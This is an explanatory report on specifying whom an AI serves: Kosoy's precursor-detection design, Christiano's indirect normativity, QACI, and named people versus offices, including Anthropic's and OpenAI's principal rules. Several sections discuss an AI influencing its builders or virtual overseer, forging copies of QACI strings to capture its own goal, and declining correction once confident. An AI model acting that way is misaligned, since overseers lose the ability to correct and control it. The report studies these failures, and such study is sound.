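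Behaviour may still not determine what a person wants. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which restates the design, Kosoy conjectures that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. In the comments, a reader asked about changing the utility of situations that the agent's policy never leads to, such as a strange position on a Go board. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false as stated, though she thinks another version may be true. If Ben never had to choose between his salary and Chen's safety, his behaviour may fit several utility functions, and an AI with more power than Ben would have to choose between them.

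The approach does help with the pointers problem. If designers attach sensors to a person's muscles, an AI might learn to refer to the sensors instead of the person. Kosoy's AI looks for the person's program in its model of the whole world, so no sensor defines who that person is.

### Who counts as a precursor

An agent H is a precursor of an AI G under hypothesis Θ if there is a policy σ such that, had H followed it, G's source code would never have run. Ben is a precursor because he could have deleted the project. The test is very broad. Erin also qualifies if she could have stopped the project from outside, as does a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.

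The AI next classifies the precursors and keeps the humans. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis. This rule is mainly meant to guard against simulation hypotheses, in which a distant agent runs the AI's whole apparent world to steer the AI. Finally, the AI follows some combination of the utility functions of the humans it kept.

The definition implicitly sets the cutoff at the AI's first run. Nobody can prevent a program from ever running once it has run, so only what people could have done before then matters. If the AI later persuades its company to hire a team of iron enthusiasts, being hired doesn't make them precursors. The AI also can't create a maker who is easy to please, because its search for precursors leaves open what it will do, and an agent whose existence depends on the AI's own policy doesn't count as running.

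Kosoy applies the same reasoning to an AI that alters people, writing that "only pre-modification humans are detected as precursors". People who have summarised the design add that the AI infers the user's wishes only from what they did before launch. It would gain nothing by changing Ana's mind, so its goal is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable. If the same program does the learning, the date also falls before the end of training, so the AI has no chance to influence its builders first.

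The AI can still estimate how Ana, as she was at launch, would have responded to a report she never read. Many programs fit the record of her behaviour but differ in what they would do next, and the AI picks the one that scores best as an agent. But if the real Ana later reaches a different view, the AI doesn't follow her.

The definition refers to the AI's own source code, so it treats copying the system differently from rewriting it. If Erin copies the system unchanged, the copy is the same program, which would have run without her, so copying it does not make her a precursor. If her team rewrites the code, the result is a new program that the team could have prevented. If that program ran the same procedure, it would detect Erin as one of its makers.

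### Which precursor is the user

Kosoy later proposed a way to pick out the user by causal closeness. It works roughly as follows:

1. Imagine that the AI takes a random action at some moment. Measure how many bits of information another agent's later observations contain about that action.
2. Make the same measurement in the other direction, from the agent's actions to the AI's observations.
3. Find the agents that the AI can affect after it starts and that can affect it in return by some time t.
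4. Start with a small t and increase it. The first precursor to qualify is the user.

Suppose Ana is at the terminal when the system starts and answers its first message within two seconds. Chen reads about it by email the next morning, and Erin hears of it a month later. At t = 2 seconds, only Ana qualifies.

The measurements are lopsided in practice. If the AI prints one of 16 equally likely symbols, Ana's observations contain all 4 bits of information about its choice. A camera captures far less of what goes on in Ana's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value where only the user should qualify, and then choosing the agent with the strongest two-way connection. The AI must still check that this agent is a precursor, because otherwise it could create a new agent and place it closer to itself than Ana is.

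This procedure identifies whoever was with the AI when it started, even if that person didn't build it. If Dara was at the terminal, logged in as Ben, and could have cancelled the launch, the AI would serve Dara. The designers would have to control who is in the room as carefully as they control the code. Kosoy describes an AI that starts up in a room with its user. The two form a short, tight causal loop that no other agent shares, and she warns that the room must not contain other agents.

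Kosoy also assumes a single user. In the simplest version of the 2023 design, the AI discards any hypothesis under which it finds no user or more than one, so Ana, Ben and Chen couldn't all be its users. She leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, and speculates that the AI could arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

### When hypotheses disagree about the user

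The AI fills in each row of the two-dimensional table separately, and the design doesn't require the user to be the same person under every hypothesis. Ben may be the user in one row and Dara in another. The AI then has to choose one policy for all the rows.

Suppose the logs show only that someone used Ben's account at launch. The AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to Ben alone being at the terminal, 0.2 to Dara alone and 0.5 to both. It discards the last hypothesis because it contains two users. The other two then have relative weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the AI plans without considering outcomes in the case it considers most likely.

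Ben wants to release some software now and Dara wants to hold it back. In each hypothesis, the AI counts only the utility of that hypothesis's user.

| Plan | Ben's utility, if he is the user | Dara's utility, if she is the user | Average at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Release in stages | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Hold back | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the AI averages utilities, it releases the software in stages. Kosoy's alternative is a vote on policies, in which each hypothesis has votes in proportion to its prior probability. She suggests a rule called a maximal lottery, which picks the option that beats every other by a majority if there is one, and otherwise may choose at random. Here "release now" wins because the hypothesis with Ben as the user has 60% of the votes. If that hypothesis had 45% instead, holding back would win, while averaging would still favour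 a release in stages.

Averaging has a different weakness, because its result depends on how the AI compares two people's utilities. If it recorded Dara's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, holding back would score 4 and a staged release 3.62. Kosoy writes only that the AI should normalise the utility functions "somehow". Voting avoids this problem because it uses only each user's order of preference.

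But voting can also remove the reason to find out who the user is. Suppose the AI could check a camera recording and then do what the right person wants, but checking reduces the value of the result by 0.05. This plan is worth 0.95 to either user, so averaging favours it over everything in the table. In the vote it loses to an immediate release, which is worth 1 if Ben is the user. Each vote is calculated as if its own hypothesis were true, so checking appears only to lose 0.05. This seems a strong reason to prefer averaging for a system that has to find its principal.

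The 2023 version averages first and then adds a round of bargaining among the possible users. The AI infers each user's beliefs and utility function, then looks for a policy that is better for every user than the result of averaging. If both users value plans as in the table and those three plans are the only options, bargaining changes nothing, because no mixture of the plans gives both Ben more than 0.7 and Dara more than 0.8.

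Kosoy hopes such disagreements will fade. She conjectures that two agents of the kind her theory describes, living in the same universe with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will come to hold similar beliefs. The user knows her own identity, so an AI that shares her evidence should settle on hypotheses in which she is the user. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy isn't sure that humans are agents of the right kind. In an earlier version, she noted that the result might also require the AI and the user to have similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user.

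### Kosoy's own doubts

Kosoy listed three main concerns about the original design, the first being that its definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. One appears when the AI is certain that Ben built it. To test whether Ben is a precursor, the AI must suppose that he acted otherwise. This contradicts any hypothesis that implies he built it, so the calculation gives no result. The definition can therefore miss people whose role is certain. To fix this, Kosoy proposed running the test on coarser versions of the hypothesis that leave Ben's choice open and aren't much harder to describe.

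She also had no concrete plan for a classifier that could reliably tell humans from other precursors, and she thought building one would need knowledge from outside computer science.

Her last concern is that the AI won't defer to its users. Once it is confident that it has correctly detected and classified its precursors, it lets them overrule it only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. If it has mistaken Dara for Ben, it gives Ben's protests no special weight. Kosoy replies that the idea of an AI that accepts correction is poorly specified, and that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. I find the second point more persuasive, because designers could use such tools to check whom the AI had detected before letting it act.

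### Soto's criticism

Soto's *A Short Critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* begins by pointing out that the design relies heavily on one piece of mathematics. Even if the mathematics works, Soto argues, the AI would extract its goal from messy human behaviour and could carry quirks of our civilisation into the future along with our values. The users may want later generations to decide things for themselves, but the AI would still be acting on an extrapolation from people at one moment. Kosoy answered that she doesn't consider such lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her view, what matters is satisfying her present preferences, which may already include humanity's long-term flourishing.

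A more technical objection is that the bridge transform finds programs whose outputs the world contains information about, rather than the programs that actually run. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a theory and another searches for proof that there isn't one. If one succeeds, the other can't, so a world that runs only the first also contains information about the second. If so, the AI in the running example might find Ben in a world that contains only something correlated with him.

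Soto then gave a stranger example. One program searches for a model of a theory, which would show that the theory is consistent. Another simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and it outputs whether the person screamed. Soto asked whether running the first program creates a person, since the two outputs are linked. Kosoy said no, because a real or simulated person produces many other outputs along the way, and the bridge transform wouldn't count those as computed if the world contained only the answer to the search. Soto accepted this. By the same reasoning, a log of Ben's approvals isn't Ben, though a program that matched him in every possible situation would be.

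Soto's main worry was that the AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one. He doubted that any filter designed by humans could remove all those that point to the wrong user. Kosoy replied that cryptographers also face an enormous range of possible attacks, yet have protocols that resist all of them under certain assumptions. She hopes for a similar theorem, and no longer thinks the AI needs a model of human cognition to do the filtering. The analogy shows that a large search space doesn't by itself rule out a reliable filter, but the theorem still has to be proved.

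Soto also doubted that anyone understands computation well enough to build a theory of it into an AI's goal. Kosoy's theory, for example, gives no definite count of how many copies of a computation a world runs, yet a user might care a great deal about the number. I think this is the deepest objection to the design as an answer to ontological crises. The AI can keep looking for its makers however often it revises its physics, but only because its designers assumed in advance that people are programs. The AI has no way to correct that assumption if it turns out to be wrong.

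### Revisions since 2022

Kosoy renamed the design Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation, or COSI. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as somebody else, but much more effectively.

The most important repair removes a restriction in the underlying theory. The original bridge transform could limit the probability that a program wasn't running, but it always left open that every program was. As a result, an AI could never prefer a world that ran fewer computations. The destruction of everything was always the worst outcome, yet most people can imagine worlds worse than an empty one. Soto thought a solution would take a breakthrough. Ogren's 2025 account replaces the transform with a more conservative one, built from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows. An AI could then represent a user who wants some things never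 to happen.

The design as a whole was still informal in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a complete mathematical specification since. Kosoy planned to turn the informal model into a rigorous one with unrealistic assumptions, and then work towards something engineers could build. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, values the design mainly as a proof of concept. He guesses that some variant could eventually work, but expects better ideas to come along.

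Kosoy has since said that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on some version of COSI, once researchers have developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions on scaled-down models. She would support a global moratorium that bound her own group too. Without one, she doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus, because she expects other projects to produce an unaligned superintelligence first.

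## Designs that identify people by recorded data

Kosoy's AI has to find its user in the world. An AI could instead take its goal from a virtual person, whom the designers define mathematically from a recording of a real person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specifies a goal of this kind. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable, instead of telling it what is valuable directly. Christiano, an alignment researcher, didn't think his version was an adequate solution. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

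### A person defined by a record

*Superintelligence 21*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the method. Applied to Ben, it goes like this:

1. Before t0, the designers collect detailed data about Ben, including what he perceives and how he responds.
2. They define virtual Ben as the simplest program that matches the data.
3. They suppose that virtual Ben has an enormous amount of computing power and can make copies of himself.
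4. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever value function virtual Ben would then report as his own.

Suppose the record D lists inputs x₁, …, xₙ and Ben's responses y₁, …, yₙ. Virtual Ben is then the shortest program p for which

p(x₁, …, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Once the record identifies this program, the program also responds to inputs that the real Ben never received, such as a request to spend a thousand years thinking about ethics.

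The AI only has to reason about what the program would output, so nobody has to run it. Similarly, a person can know that 7 to the power of a million is odd without multiplying it out.

Replying to *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum question about the proposal's name, Christiano calls the last two steps "explicit" extrapolation. It is more definite than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition because it depends on what a specific person would do in a specific favourable environment. The designers can leave most of the philosophy to virtual Ben, who has no deadline.

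### Rigid without an operator

"The smallest prime number above 100" refers to 101 whatever happens. Kripke counted descriptions like this as rigid, because mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. "The shortest program that fits D" is rigid for the same reason, and it doesn't need "actually" or "now". It also has the same content in every context, so a copy of the system, or a backup restored a year late, has the same goal as the original. Hiring Erin or persuading the living Ben to want something else doesn't change the goal.

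This works only if the designers write out the bits of D in the goal. "The shortest program that fits the data in Ben's file" is an ordinary description, so Erin could change what it refers to by adding to the file.

A purely mathematical goal also survives an ontological crisis. It refers only to strings and programs, so it stays well defined when the AI discovers that people share accounts or that atoms aren't basic. But any errors in the recorded data also stay in the goal. If D consists of messages from Ben's account, which Dara also used, the shortest program that fits them will imitate a mixture of the two, and no later discovery about the account will correct it.

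The AI will never be certain which program the goal refers to, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces given data. It therefore has to estimate what virtual Ben is like and what he would report. It is like the early astronomers who did not know that their two names for Venus referred to the same planet, except that the fact it does not know is mathematical.

Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as people could reason about the definition as people do, for example by watching people or asking them questions. The AI would learn about virtual Ben partly by finding the real Ben and talking to him. The real Ben would be a source of evidence, not part of the goal. If Erin answered from Ben's account, the AI would form a false belief about what virtual Ben would report, but could correct it once it noticed the switch.

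Virtual Ben knows nothing that happened after the recording. If the designers want the AI to serve the living builders, he has to report something like "do what Ana, Ben and Chen ask", and the AI must then find those three people in its current world model. He would have far more time than the designers to write instructions for finding them, and could work through thousands of ways the AI's model might change. In the paul-boxing discussion, Christiano similarly suggests that designers use a definition of a person only to reach an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", so that the AI asks people when the time comes. He thinks such a target is much less fragile than a direct definition of human values. If those people are the living builders, though, the designers again face the whole problem of re-locating them in the AI's world model.

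### When the simplest program is the wrong one

A program can match everything in the record and still not be a model of Ben. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described several ways this could happen. They all come from using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, to decide which program counts as the person.

A model of Ben's brain is long because it must include his memories and habits. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws, a much shorter program might describe the whole universe and give the record's location in it. The program would not have to list Ben's memories, because the laws would generate them. It would reproduce the record perfectly without isolating anything about Ben.

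Someone with far greater resources might also be simulating Ben. The simulator could predict what he would say, or secretly control his answers by altering his surroundings. A third danger is that agents who know others are trying to work out their behaviour from a formal definition may choose what to do with that in mind.

The following table gives three programs that all match Ben's record. The lengths are invented.

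| Program | Length in bits | Its output after the record ends |
|---|---|---|
| A model of Ben's brain | 1,000,000 | What Ben would do |
| Our universe, with directions to the file that holds the record | 10,000 | Whatever the file contains next |
| Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate Ben | 9,990 | Whatever the inhabitants choose |

The shortest program is the third, so the AI's goal would refer rigidly to the wrong program, and the AI would serve strangers in another universe. If the AI weighted each program by 2 to the power of minus its length, the third would still have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. The second is no better for the builders, because if Erin's team reuses the file after t0, "virtual Ben" goes on to say whatever her team writes there.

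Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity might solve one or another of these problems, but not all of them in general. For example, a measure that includes computing time would heavily penalize any program that has to simulate a universe to find out what one man says. It would be less effective against simulators who can imitate him with little computation.

Christiano was less worried about small errors in the model of the brain. Some people fear that a slightly wrong simulation of a human mind would produce nonsense. In the paul-boxing discussion, he replied that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observers can rule it out. That seems right for errors that show up within the record, but it doesn't help with the programs in the table, which all predict the record perfectly and differ only afterwards.

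### Predictions and threats

Early critics pointed out that the AI might still influence the virtual person. Virtual Ben has enough computing power to predict how the AI will behave, and he would probably want to do so before giving it a goal. If his report depends on that prediction, the AI's policy affects which goal it gets. The AI may then have a reason to adopt a policy that, when predicted, leads him to choose an easy goal. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, this is like restoring the arrow from the AI's decisions to the builder's wishes, except that the arrow now represents a prediction rather than a physical effect.

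One proposed safeguard was to bar virtual Ben's program from taking input from the AI or simulating it. But he might sensibly ignore that rule, since anyone instructing a powerful machine wants to know how it will carry out the instructions.

Agents other than the AI might take advantage of virtual Ben too. The discussion under *an argument against indirect normativity* focuses on "basilisks", a forum term for ideas that supposedly expose anyone who thinks about them to threats from a distant or future agent. Someone with vast computing power and a very long time to think might imagine such agents in enough detail to give in to their threats. One participant reports having talked several people out of worrying about basilisks, but still hopes that nobody builds an AI whose design seems vulnerable to them. The participant admits that "we don't know very much" about basilisks, and nobody in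 the discussion shows that such threats would work.

Christiano later changed the definition for other reasons. He doubted that an AI capable of gaining power would be able to reason about such an abstract and enormously long calculation. He also worried that the people in it would live so differently from real people that they might reach different or worse conclusions. In the later version, people in the real world, protected by their AI, say what they want their future to look like. They can leave harder decisions to their future selves, and the AI has to predict the answers. He hoped this would require only predictions about people and the future that a powerful AI would need to make anyway.

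A critic replied that the chain of delegation could lead to people in very improbable futures, whom the AI would otherwise have no reason to understand. Another drawback of the change is that the AI must recognise the three builders, or the people they have delegated to, in each future it predicts, so the definition now depends on the AI's world model.

### A string as an address

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, uses recorded data to specify a location, whereas Christiano's design uses it as evidence for building a model of a person. Leake and Persson, who worked on QACI at a research group called Orthogonal, published its mathematics in 2023. The definition searches possible universes for a place where a particular string of bits is stored on a computer, then considers what people there would have done if the string had been different. Christiano saw it as a hazard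 that the shortest program might consist of a universe and directions to a file, but QACI uses universes and directions on purpose.

Suppose the three builders choose Ana to answer the questions. Before launch, they would do the following:

1. They produce a first observation, O₁. This is a very large string that might include an explanation of the whole plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.
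2. They generate a unique string q, called the question, and store it on a computer. Ana has a fixed interval, say a day, in which to store an answer.
3. They produce a second observation, O₂, and then launch the AI.

The string q doesn't have to mean anything, because it is there to mark a place and a time. If the builders draw 1,000 bits at random, the chance that another random string of that length matches is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Nobody in the office could have written q down before the draw, so a file there that contains it must date from the draw or later.

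The AI's goal comes from the answer Ana would have stored if she had found a different question in place of q. The observations help the AI work out which universe it is in and where it is running.

### Finding the string in a universe

Leake and Persson represent a universe by a starting state and a rule for how that state changes over time. The possible starting states are input tapes for a universal quantum Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any quantum algorithm. If the physics of the real world is a quantum algorithm, at least one tape reproduces it.

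The definition locates a string in a universe using pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. The program *f* splits a complete state of the universe into the string and everything else, called τ, and *g* combines a string and τ into a state of the universe. For the file on Ana's laptop, *f* would read the laptop's memory from the arrangement of its particles. To determine what would have happened with a different question q′, the definition applies *g* to q′ and the original τ. The new question must be exactly as long as q so that it can replace q bit for bit.

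Many pairs of programs will find q somewhere, so the definition weights them. A location has more weight if:

- its programs are simple
- they run quickly
- they work in a state close to the intended time
- the altered universe shares as much of its past as possible with the original.

The last condition favours a universe that differs only in the question over one with a different history, where Ana might be a different sort of person. Leake points out that if q came from a quantum random process, the altered universe might be another branch of the real one, in which the process gave a different result.

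Searches in the same universe can share information. A description of how to read a certain laptop's memory may be long, but the definition counts its length only once, and each search then adds only a date and a range of memory addresses. This favours sets of locations on the same machine, as the builders would want.

Leake and Persson's design repeats the search in every possible universe. The laptop may be an arrangement of classical particles in one universe and a pattern in quantum fields in another, and each universe needs its own *f* and *g*. If the AI's theory of physics changes, it doesn't have to translate an old entry into the new theory, because it searches for the string afresh under each hypothesis and may find it in a different location. Kosoy's AI does the same with programs.

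The approach still assumes that universes are computations and that their states contain strings that fairly simple programs can read. These assumptions are weaker than Kosoy's view that people are programs. QACI runs the whole universe, including Ana's office, so it doesn't need to specify which part is Ana.

### How the design fixes a date

The date matters because the AI or someone else could make copies of q after launch. If the definition located one of those copies, whoever controlled the computer storing it could decide what "answer" followed.

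The design has two defences. First, O₂ must lie in the future of q. The real O₂ existed before launch, so any q that comes before it did too. Second, the definition favours the closest match in time. If the same *f* and *g* work in several states of a universe, it uses only the states that its distribution over time weights most heavily. When Erin backs up the laptop next year, and a pair of programs reads both the original file and the backup, the definition counts only the original.

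This example uses invented inputs and has three candidate locations for q. The first is the original file. The second is a copy that the AI wrote after launch, in a format that is very easy to read. The third is a jumble, in which a complicated program pieces together the bits of q from unrelated files that were on the laptop before launch. Let *L* be the length of the two programs in bits and *T* their running time. Ignoring other factors, the weight of a location is 2⁻ᴸ ÷ *T*, which the table multiplies by 2⁵⁰ to make the numbers readable.

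| Location | *L* | *T* | Weight | Share of total | Share if q must come before the real O₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 40 | 2 | 512 | 5.9% | 99.95% |
| Later copy | 37 | 1 | 8,192 | 94.1% | 0% |
| Jumble | 50 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.05% |

Without a date, the copy wins easily because its programs are three bits shorter and run twice as fast. Preferring the closest match doesn't exclude the copy, because different programs read it. The order rule does exclude it, so almost all the weight goes to the original file.

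But the definition also has to locate O₂, and the AI can copy that string as well. Suppose the AI writes its copy of q and then a copy of O₂, and the false O₂ gets 10% of the weight for O₂'s location. The copied question comes before the false O₂, so this pair passes the test. Its weight is 0.1 × 8,192, or about 819, while the original question's total weight is still 512. The copy has about 62% of the total. With these numbers, the copy overtakes the original as soon as the false O₂ has more than one-sixteenth of the weight. The two strings fix the date only if the second is very hard to fake.

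The preference for earlier states may not do much to favor the original over a later copy. Leake and Persson give a state *n* steps into the future a weight that falls roughly as 1/*n*². If the count begins shortly before the question, a copy at ten times the original's step count gets about a hundredth of the original's weight for time. If the count begins at the start of the universe, a copy made a year after the original gets almost the same weight.

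### From a new question to an answer

The string q is known in advance, so the definition can search for it exactly. It can't search for Ana's answers this way, because nobody knows what she would write in reply to a question she never saw. Leake and Persson therefore attach a signature, a long string computed from a seed, to every answer. After inserting q′, the definition runs the altered universe forward and looks for a string that ends with the right signature.

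People must be able to compute signatures before launch, but the AI must never be able to. The computation must also take longer than the programs that locate answers can run. Otherwise a program could make up both an answer and its signature, and output them as if it had located them in a universe where Ana had written nothing. One suggestion is to use a calculation that needs a quantum computer and restrict the AI to classical ones.

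The first inserted question is something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. Ana's answer must be a piece of mathematics that scores each of the AI's possible actions. The AI acts once, choosing the action it expects to score highest. Under Christiano's approval-directed scheme, which *Superintelligence 21* also describes, an AI similarly takes the action it expects an overseer to rate highest after long consideration.

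Ana doesn't have to finish the job in a day. Her answer can include calls to the same question-and-answer procedure, so she can write notes and a formula that submits them as the next question. Another version of Ana then begins from the same morning, reads the notes and continues. The series can be very long, but each version knows only as much of the earlier work as the previous one wrote down. This gives Ana something like virtual Ben's ability to copy himself, without anybody having to define her as a program.

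Several universes and locations will usually remain possible, so the definition averages the scores they lead to or combines them through a form of bargaining. Leake and Persson consider bargaining because they would prefer to stop one scoring system from gaining influence by threatening another. They also adjust the scores for each location of q so that no location loses weight merely because its answers are hard to find.

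### Who the principal is

QACI refers to whatever produces a signed answer after the question appears on the laptop, not to Ana herself. If Dara answered in Ana's place that day, the AI would follow Dara's scoring. The builders can prevent this with ordinary precautions, such as locking the door, but they have to take them before launch.

The goal is therefore close to obeying whatever arrives on a channel, but QACI limits the channel to a short interval in the past, which Erin can't inherit. Ana can also use her answer to bring in the other builders or anybody else. The design counts as serving the builders' wishes at t0, unless her answer tells the AI to follow somebody's later wishes.

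If it does, the AI must find living people, but QACI gives it a useful place to start. The definition passes the locations to Ana's formula, which could try to identify "the person who typed this answer" in the located state of each universe and then follow that person's body forward in time. This would be a practical way to connect a stored name with a person in a revised world model, because it starts from a particular event rather than an old entry such as BEN. Somebody would still have to define "person", "typed" and "body" in terms that work in every universe. Ana could spend her long series of days on that, but nobody has shown that she would succeed.

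### Two kinds of mislocation

Leake distinguishes two ways the search could find the wrong thing. In a "naive" mislocation, such as the jumble in the table, the programs match the string without capturing what the designers meant. If *g* changed those scattered bits, it would damage several unrelated files, and Ana would never see a readable question. Mislocations of this kind should mostly lose to simpler ones, and those that remain give garbled results that favour nobody in particular.

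In the other, adversarial kind, an agent arranges its part of the universe to attract as much of the weight as it can. The agent might be the AI itself, trying to make its own task easier, or a remote civilisation that wants to control the AI. Leake wants the definition to withstand an AI that fills nearly all the space it can reach with fake questions and answers, each as easy to locate as possible. She proposed finding the first instance of the AI and considering only intervals before it, which the later mathematics does using O₂.

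This protects against copies in the AI's future better than against simulations of its past. Suppose a remote civilisation simulates the builders' office from the day they drew q until launch. The simulation contains q, O₂ and a version of Ana, all in the right order, and the simulators can rewrite her answer before anybody signs it. Only the weights can distinguish this office from the original, because describing a simulation inside another universe takes extra length and computing time. Christiano described such simulators in 2011, and QACI makes their task harder without ruling it out.

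Leake and Persson leave several other matters open:

- They would like a formal way to check that neither the AI nor a program that locates answers is computing signatures.
- They rely on O₁ and O₂ to be distinctive enough. They consider letting parts of the observations be looked up from the world when the AI needs them, instead of fixing every bit in advance.
- They could also locate the AI's code or its chosen action, to tie the other locations more closely to the real system, but they aren't sure that this would prevent the failures that worry them.
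- Instead of scores for actions, Ana could return a utility function over whole histories. An AI might then disregard hijacked simulations because it could affect little inside them, but Leake and Persson don't see how to make that work, or whether it would help.

They also mark some definitions as provisional. The largest practical difficulty is that the search covers every possible universe, so no computer could carry it out. The AI has to guess the result, and the design depends on those guesses being good. A participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion thought that Christiano's proposal might be as hard as the problem it is meant to solve, and the same objection applies at least as strongly to QACI. The definition is precise enough that the AI's guesses can be right or wrong. But an AI that can estimate what Ana would have written in trillions of altered universes could probably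 also find the living Ana and ask her.

Little criticism of QACI itself has been published. One reader asked Leake for concrete examples of the question, the answer and the AI in measurable terms, and comments on the full mathematics mostly concern its notation. In 2023 Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details. No revised version appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of the location method. Leake thought some experiments might be possible. Researchers could, for instance, store a string in a small simulated universe, add copies and decoys, and measure how often the original gets the most weight.

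## Choosing between named people and an office

Fixing the principal to Ana, Ben and Chen keeps Erin out, but it ties the system to three people who will change jobs, grow old and die. The designers could instead name an office, which different people hold in turn under a set of rules. One example is a three-seat committee whose members the company's board appoints. A reference to the committee can be as rigid as a reference to Ben, because a committee can stay the same while its members change.

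### What can happen to a builder

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen hold the committee's three seats at t0. The table shows how three versions of the system would respond to later events in Ben's life.

| After t0 | Serves what the builders come to want | Serves what they wanted at t0 | Serves the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben dies | It has only his past wishes to go on | No effect | It follows whoever the board puts in his seat |
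| Ben joins a competitor | It still follows him | No effect | It stops following him |
| Ben develops dementia | It follows his confused wishes, unless a rule excludes them | No effect | It follows him until the board removes him |
| A criminal threatens Ben | It may do what the criminal demands | No effect | It complies if the committee approves the request |
| Ben changes his mind | It follows his new view | No effect | It follows his new view if the committee adopts it |

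The option in the middle column is the best of the three against threats, because a criminal gains nothing by frightening Ben if the system ignores everything he says now. But Ben can't report a mistake either, and the system will still be carrying out the builders' old wishes after all three are dead.

If the system follows a majority vote of the living builders, each death changes how the group makes decisions. After Ben dies, Ana and Chen can deadlock. After Chen dies, Ana has sole control, though nobody decided she should, and by then she may be old and easy to pressure.

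Dementia is a problem for any rule that consults a person's current mind. Asking what Ben would want if he knew more and thought faster may not help. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that people with Alzheimer's disease, extrapolated on their own, might not want what others would call a rescue. A record of Ben's wishes from t0 works better here, like the medical instructions people write down while they are still well.

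Threats pose a different problem. If a criminal is holding Ben's family, Ben sincerely wants the system to comply with the criminal's demands. The designers could tell the system to follow what Ben would want if nobody were threatening him, but it would then have to detect the threat. A committee makes coercion harder, because the criminal has to frighten two people instead of one.

The most ordinary event in the table is a change of job. A named person who left for a competitor would keep a third of the say over the system, and few companies would accept that for a system they pay for and whose actions they are responsible for.

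### Current practice

The largest AI developers give authority to organisations and roles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. The January 2026 version gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Whether somebody is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so one person can be both.

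No individual at Anthropic is named as one of Claude's principals. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The reason Anthropic gives is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has any special wisdom.

Anthropic also tells Claude to stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has bypassed those processes, such as a thief who has taken its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or an employee who is training it without authorisation. The same applies if people commit extreme misconduct through the official processes themselves. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being retrained or shut down.

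Anthropic's instruction is an alternative to fixing the principal. After a theft, a system with this instruction would serve nobody until the proper authority returned, while a system tied to Ana, Ben and Chen would try to find them and carry on serving them. The system with Anthropic's instruction needs to recognise only that something has gone badly wrong, which is probably easier than finding three people in a revised world model.

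OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that its models should follow when goals conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that every policy and instruction has an authority level. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. The root level contains OpenAI's own rules, which developers and users can't override. So OpenAI ranks first for its models, as Anthropic does for Claude on matters of safety.

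Under either arrangement, if Erin takes over a developer's job from Ben, she also takes over his authority. This is usually what everyone wants, although the report has so far treated it as the fault to repair. If an engineer resigns on Friday, the product should obey the replacement on Monday. An office also keeps the people in charge accountable, because the board can remove a committee member who abuses the position. If the designers fix a list of names for good, nobody can take Ben off it.

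### The people behind a company's name

An AI that serves a company by name will serve the same company next year, but other people may be making its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, shows how this can happen. It describes two bodies with lasting power over the company:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board.
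- The Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders organised, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November with the founders' vote in place.

The membership of the trust that chooses the majority of Anthropic's board has already changed a good deal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had joined in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees were new since the start of summer. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, trustees serve for one year and elect future trustees.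 The people behind "Anthropic" could therefore change without anyone breaking a rule or seizing control.

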